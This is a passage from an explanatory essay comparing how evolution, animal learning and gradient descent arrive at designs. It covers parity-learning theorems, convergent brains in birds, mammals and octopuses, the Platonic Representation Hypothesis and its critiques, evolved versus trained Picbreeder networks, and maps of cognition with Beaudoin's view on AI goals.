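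The proof of the first result works by recovering single examples from averages. Suppose a slope equals the share of a batch's inputs that begin with 1. In a batch of 20, that share must be a multiple of 1/20, so a sufficiently precise slope gives the exact number of such inputs. The procedure then adds a second bit to this starting pattern, takes a new batch and counts the matches again. Once only one example in a batch matches the pattern, the other slopes give the rest of that example. After collecting enough examples, the network can run any learning method on them, including the one with linear equations.

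That network is extremely artificial. Abbe and colleagues design its layers to carry out a chosen method like an ordinary program, and its slopes so that gradient descent merely supplies the data the method needs. The theorem therefore shows that following slopes doesn't by itself rule out learning parity, but not that an ordinary network would learn it. The second result holds for every network, including ones designed for the purpose, so it is much more informative about the limits of training.

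### How far the theorems apply in practice

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that several standard network architectures can learn parities that depend on only a few conditions. There are only 1,140 ways to choose three conditions from 20, and the gradient can contain a detectable signal of the right three. The networks showed no visible improvement for a long time and then learned the rule quickly, but measurements of their weights showed steady progress before that. When the parity depends on more conditions, the signal is weaker and training takes much longer.

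Intermediate targets make even a large parity easy to find. Suppose the hidden set contains all 20 conditions, and the niche first rewards the parity of two of them, then of three, and so on up to all 20. At the first stage, a lineage has at most 190 pairs to test. At the next stage it has 18 conditions to try adding, then 17, and the whole sequence takes at most 361 tests. The running sum helped the transformer learn multiplication in much the same way.

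Valiant thought that biological evolution works through such stages. Simple rules evolve first, and later rules can use their results as conditions. Every layer has to be useful when it appears. He suggested that this could explain why living things consist of so many small modules, since selection can find a small module but not a large set of interdependent parts. The theory doesn't specify how often suitable sequences of targets occur in nature.

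It is also unknown whether real evolution has powers that the model lacks. Valiant conjectured that a learner with individual examples could match any such powers. Little experimental work bears on the question. When Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated the framework on six kinds of target in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, they described it as still largely untested.

Parity may matter little to animals. Valiant acknowledged that it looks biologically unnatural, and his theory predicts that evolution doesn't rely on it. The difference between learning from single events and selecting on total scores matters much more. A rat that falls ill after one unfamiliar meal can avoid that flavour for the rest of its life. Evolution can give rats an inborn dislike of a poison only if rats that avoid it leave more offspring over many generations.

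## Whether different routes arrive at the same designs

A rat that learned to avoid a poison after one bad meal and a rat born with a dislike of it may both leave the same food alone, even though they differ inside. If the food became harmless, the learned dislike might fade and the inborn one might not.

We can compare the designs that different routes produce by their behaviour, internal representation and architecture. Internal representation is how a system's inner states stand for things, including which things it treats as similar. If only one design could meet a niche's requirements, every successful route would arrive at it. If many designs could, the result may depend on where the route started and which steps it allowed.

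### Planning in birds and mammals

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived roughly 320 million years ago, and large brains have since evolved separately in the two groups. Mammals rely on the cortex, a mostly six-layered sheet of cells, for planning. Birds have no such sheet, and the corresponding part of their forebrain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of cells.

Some birds do as well as apes on tests of planning. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017, *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering*) taught ravens to open a puzzle box with a stone. They took the box away, later let the birds choose between the stone and other objects, and then brought the box back after 15 minutes or, in another test, 17 hours. The ravens usually chose the stone and used it when the box returned.

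Ravens and apes may still solve the problem in different ways. In *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, Lind (2018) simulated a learner that never imagines the future and only attaches value to objects that have led to rewards. Its choices matched the results from ravens and apes because it had already learned to value the tool during training.

Tool-making raises a similar difficulty. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) described a captive crow that bent straight wire into hooks to lift food out of a tube. Rutz and colleagues later saw wild-caught crows of the same species bend twigs while making tools, so what looked like a new invention may have been an existing habit applied to a new material.

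Brain recordings provide better evidence of convergence. Veit and Nieder (2013), in *Abstract Rule Neurons in the Endbrain Support Intelligent Behaviour in Corvid Songbirds*, trained crows to pick either the picture they had just seen or a different one. A colour or a sound indicated which rule applied. Some cells at the back of the forebrain responded to the rule, whether a colour or a sound had indicated it. Monkeys have similar cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

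The wiring is partly similar too. *A Cortex-Like Canonical Circuit in the Avian Forebrain* (Stacho and colleagues, 2020) reports that fibres in the sensory parts of the pallium of pigeons and owls form a regular grid, much like the layers and columns of mammalian cortex. *Evolutionary Convergence of Sensory Circuits in the Pallium of Amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, 2025) compares how sensory circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. The neurons form in different places and at different times in the three animals, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately.

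Birds and mammals seem to have converged in some of their circuits as well as in behaviour. But both inherited the same basic kinds of neuron and a forebrain with a pallium from their common ancestor, which may have made some solutions easier to reach than others.

### The octopus

The octopus is a more independent case, because its last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses learn from experience and explore new objects, and some carry coconut shells to use later as shelter. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms.

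Sumbre and colleagues (2001), in *Control of Octopus Arm Extension by a Peripheral Motor Program*, cut the nerve connections between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm. The arm extended almost as it does in an intact animal. The brain can therefore start a movement while neurons in the arm control the details. The vertebrate spinal cord also controls some movements without the brain, but unlike the octopus, no vertebrate has most of its neurons in its limbs.

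An octopus's brain can direct an arm using information the arm doesn't have, so the arms are not independent minds. *Octopus vulgaris Uses Visual Information to Determine the Location of Its Arm* (Gutnick et al., 2011) showed that octopuses can learn to guide an arm through a maze by watching where the food is.

Some parts of the octopus's design resemble those of other animals. When it brings food to its mouth, it stiffens its boneless arm into segments with temporary joints, rather like a human arm. Its vertical lobe, which is important for learning, spreads signals over about 25 million small cells and then gathers them onto far fewer large ones, as the insect mushroom body does in a similar arrangement. Yet Shomrat and colleagues found in 2011 that the octopus and its relative the cuttlefish strengthen connections at different stages of this circuit when they learn. Whether the octopus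 has the same architecture as a vertebrate therefore depends on how finely one describes it. Barron and colleagues put octopuses and vertebrates in the same class, laminated brains, but a description that included the division of work between brain and limbs would separate them.

### Do large networks come to represent the world alike?

Artificial networks are easier to compare because researchers can read every internal value. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things on a cave wall. Images and text are the shadows, and the world that produces them is the reality.

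To measure convergence, they gave two networks the same items and listed the k items that each network placed closest to each one:

```
score = average over all items of (neighbours on both lists / k)
```

If one network's three nearest neighbours for a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat, and another's are a wolf, a cat and a sofa, the score for the dog is 2/3. The measure does not use the raw numbers inside the networks, which would differ even if both networks organised the items the same way.

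Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also compared vision networks with language networks, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language networks agreed more with the vision networks, although the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. If each network listed the ten nearest neighbours of each item in a set of 1,000, a score of 0.16 would mean that two networks shared between one and two neighbours per item, while unrelated networks would share about 0.1 of a neighbour on average. The score is far above chance, and the researchers left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflects noise or a real difference.

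"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that networks converge mainly because each new task rules out some ways of representing the world. If a million are possible and each task eliminates nine-tenths of those that remain, three tasks leave 1,000 and six leave one. Larger networks should also be more likely to contain the best representation, and a preference for simple solutions should narrow the choice further.

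They also worked out what the shared representation might be in an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling pairs of things that occur together from random pairs. If f(a) is the list of numbers that such a network assigns to a, then after ideal training

```
f(a) · f(b)  =  log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]  +  constant
```

P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together, and the dot means multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results. If mud and boots each appear in 2 per cent of scenes and appear together in 1 per cent, the ratio is 25 and its natural logarithm is about 3.2. A network trained on captions would arrive at the same value if people mentioned mud and boots exactly when each was present.

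Real captions leave out most of what an image shows. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, agreement between language and vision networks rose, as the argument predicts. They also accept that an image can hardly express a belief in free speech, and that a network built for one narrow purpose may not converge with others.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that a network's size alone can raise similarity scores. For example, taking the best match among all pairs of layers favours deep networks, which have more pairs. If the scores were independent noise, the best of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 900 about 3.2. The researchers corrected for such effects by shuffling the items and measuring how much similarity remained by chance.

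*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger networks largely disappeared on three measures of overall geometry but remained on measures that compare neighbours. Larger networks were more alike in which items they represented as close to one another, but not in how close those items were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that performance is linked to similarity only on the neighbour measure.

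Other critics object to inferring that networks capture reality because their representations are similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. If an internal state occurs with dogs and also with foxes seen at dusk, it might stand for dogs, with some errors, or for anything that looks like a dog. Two networks could share that state without either having found the right category. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks share a structure of meanings, but argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them.

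The evidence that trained networks agree about neighbours is fairly good, but it reveals little about whether the route matters, because the networks compared all came from gradient descent. Huh and colleagues also point out that researchers share preferences and hardware, which could make their networks alike regardless of what the world is like. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question from still images and text to networks that predict the results of actions, but testing whether the route matters requires networks that reached the same behaviour in different ways.

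### The same skull from two routes

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison of this kind, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a point's position and returned its colour. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made new networks by changing the parents' weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Users didn't have to aim for a particular picture and could continue from what others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

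The researchers rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to produce the same picture by gradient descent over 100,000 steps. The two skulls looked identical, so the networks behaved almost exactly alike, but their weights differed.

Because the input is only a position, each unit's response to every input can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units formed a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

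The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, varying some weights changed the height of the mouth or made one eye wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. The researchers found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, varying a single weight swung the stem from side to side.

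Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces, and entangled because a change to one feature disturbs others. They found that networks with a standard type of unit were just as disorderly, so the choice of unit does not explain the disorder. Changing many weights together along random directions also disrupted the trained network's skull far more than the evolved network's, so the order was not simply hidden in combinations of units.

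This experiment exposes a weakness in the argument that more tasks leave fewer possible representations. Tasks test behaviour, so if two networks give the same output for every input, no further task can eliminate one and keep the other. Something else has to favour one internal organisation over the other, such as a preference for simple solutions or a need to change later.

It is less clear which part of the route made the difference. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and only later the skull, so the skull could reuse what its ancestors had. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues mention, the same evolutionary program had to reproduce particular Picbreeder images without human guidance, and the resulting networks had many more units and connections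 than the originals. The lack of a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between mutation and gradient descent.

The comparison is also very small, with only three evolved networks. They came from a site where people liked regular pictures and had reasons to pick parents whose offspring varied in interesting ways. Each trained network was trained on a single picture, and its training did not reward the ability to produce variations. If a network had to draw thousands of skulls, a shared rule for symmetry might be the easiest solution, but the researchers did not test this. The transformers that learned modular addition show that gradient descent can find a compact rule.

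Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar flaws. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed when asked about chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 answered correctly, but it could have either a unified procedure or more separate ones, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

### A map of cognition

If the route influences the result, some possible designs may be missing because no route has led to them. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) look for such gaps by placing living, artificial and mixed systems on three maps. Each map has three dimensions but no units, so it shows only roughly where systems lie relative to one another.

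| Map | Dimensions | Where systems fall |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly without neurons | spatial, computational and developmental complexity | bacteria, slime moulds, organs, organoids, xenobots |
| With brains or computers | agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | animals across a wide range of agency, machines mostly low |
| People with AI | complexity of the AI, human control, depth of exchange | from robot vacuum cleaners to brain-computer interfaces |

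The paper's figure for the third map replaces human control with the complexity of human cognition, so a system's position on that map is uncertain even on the paper's own terms.

The second map has the most striking gap, since it shows no machines with both high computational complexity and high agency. Many machines have high computational complexity, and humans have both. Ant colonies combine simple individuals with dense interaction, and honeybees add more individual learning.

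Solé and colleagues define agency by how much a system's choices affect its own survival. A frog's agency is high because it will starve if it stops catching flies, whereas a chess program's is close to zero because it stays on the disk even if it plays badly.

Much of the gap follows from this definition. People can pause, copy and restart software, so its survival is largely independent of what it does. Putting the only copy of a chess program in a robot that had to find its own electricity would raise the program's agency, and making a backup would lower it again, without changing how the program chose its moves. The dimension therefore describes a system's niche as well as its design. It identifies a real difference between animals and most machines, but a machine's low position doesn't show that its architecture is incapable of more agency.

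Groups that mix insects and robots show that some functions depend little on what the parts are made of. In the groups Solé and colleagues describe, the robots copied the insects' social signals. The mixed groups reached decisions in the same way as groups of insects alone, and the robots could influence the outcome even when they were a minority.

### Four reasons for an empty region

Solé and colleagues attribute the empty regions on such maps to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of engineering, and say that those on the first map do not mark impossible designs. It helps to distinguish four explanations for an empty region, because each requires different evidence.

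| Why the region is empty | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| No such design can work | a physical or mathematical limit that applies to every route |
| The routes tried can't reach it | the design works when someone builds it another way, but repeated attempts by the old routes fail |
| A route can reach it but doesn't favour it | the design appears when conditions change, or disappears when they return |
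| Nobody has looked | wider surveys or new tests find examples |

A human genome can't list every connection in the brain, because the list would be hundreds of thousands of times too long. Failed attempts alone can't show that a design is impossible in this way. Before Kumar and colleagues put the skull network into layers, they tried to train its original, sparser architecture from random weights, and all three attempts got stuck. Someone who saw only those failures might have concluded that the architecture couldn't draw a skull, even though it does so with the evolved weights.

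Researchers have induced large-headed supersoldiers in some ants, a design that is reachable but not favoured. They could test whether selection keeps supersoldiers out of ordinary colonies by establishing colonies that have them and seeing whether the caste disappears over generations, and whether it persists in a niche where large heads are useful.

A survey has to cover many species before failing to find an ability is good evidence that the ability is rare or absent. If 1 per cent of species had some ability, a random sample of 300 species would miss it about 5 per cent of the time. Researchers have tested far fewer species than that on most cognitive tasks, and haven't chosen them at random. A test can also miss an ability that a species has, for instance if the test requires hands.

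A single working example shows that a region of the map can be filled. The part of the third map where people hold long, flexible conversations with machines was almost empty until large language models arrived. Solé and colleagues expect systems that combine living and artificial parts to fill other gaps. A working system of this kind would not show whether evolution or engineering alone could have reached the same design.

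### Placing current AI systems

Luc Beaudoin, a cognitive scientist who took his doctorate under Sloman, applies Sloman's framework to current AI. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* (2026), he argues that the useful question is what kind of architecture a particular system has. He considers one discontinuity especially important, between systems that pursue goals other people give them and systems that generate, revise and abandon their own top-level goals.

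By this standard, many current AI systems do not generate their own top-level goals. They can divide a task into smaller goals, use tools and revise a plan, but a user sets the task. Beaudoin contrasts them with an imagined household robot that is vacuuming when its owner collapses. The robot stops vacuuming and calls for help, which he counts as a new top-level goal because it doesn't help with the vacuuming.

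In *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* (2026), Beaudoin compares humans, great apes and current AI on a long list of architectural properties, such as working memory, narrative and the ability to improve one's own methods of learning. He warns against assuming that similar functions share the same mechanism. A language model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, resembles human working memory, but human working memory is also tied to perception, action and lasting motives. He thinks humans differ from AI mainly in how such abilities combine and develop over a lifetime.

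This is closer to Sloman's consumer report than to a single score, and it separates a system's present performance from its potential. But the ratings are Beaudoin's approximate judgements, and he says the rows measure different kinds of thing. "Contemporary AI" also covers systems with very different tools and forms of memory, so a single rating can't place any one of them precisely.

The discontinuity about goals needs a clearer test as well. A designer could give the vacuuming robot a permanent instruction to keep its owner safe, and calling for help would then be a smaller goal that serves it. The robot would behave the same way. Human goals raise a similar problem, since evolution and upbringing supply many of the concerns behind them. To decide which side a system falls on, researchers would have to examine how its goals form and whether experience can create lasting concerns that neither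 its designers nor its users specified.
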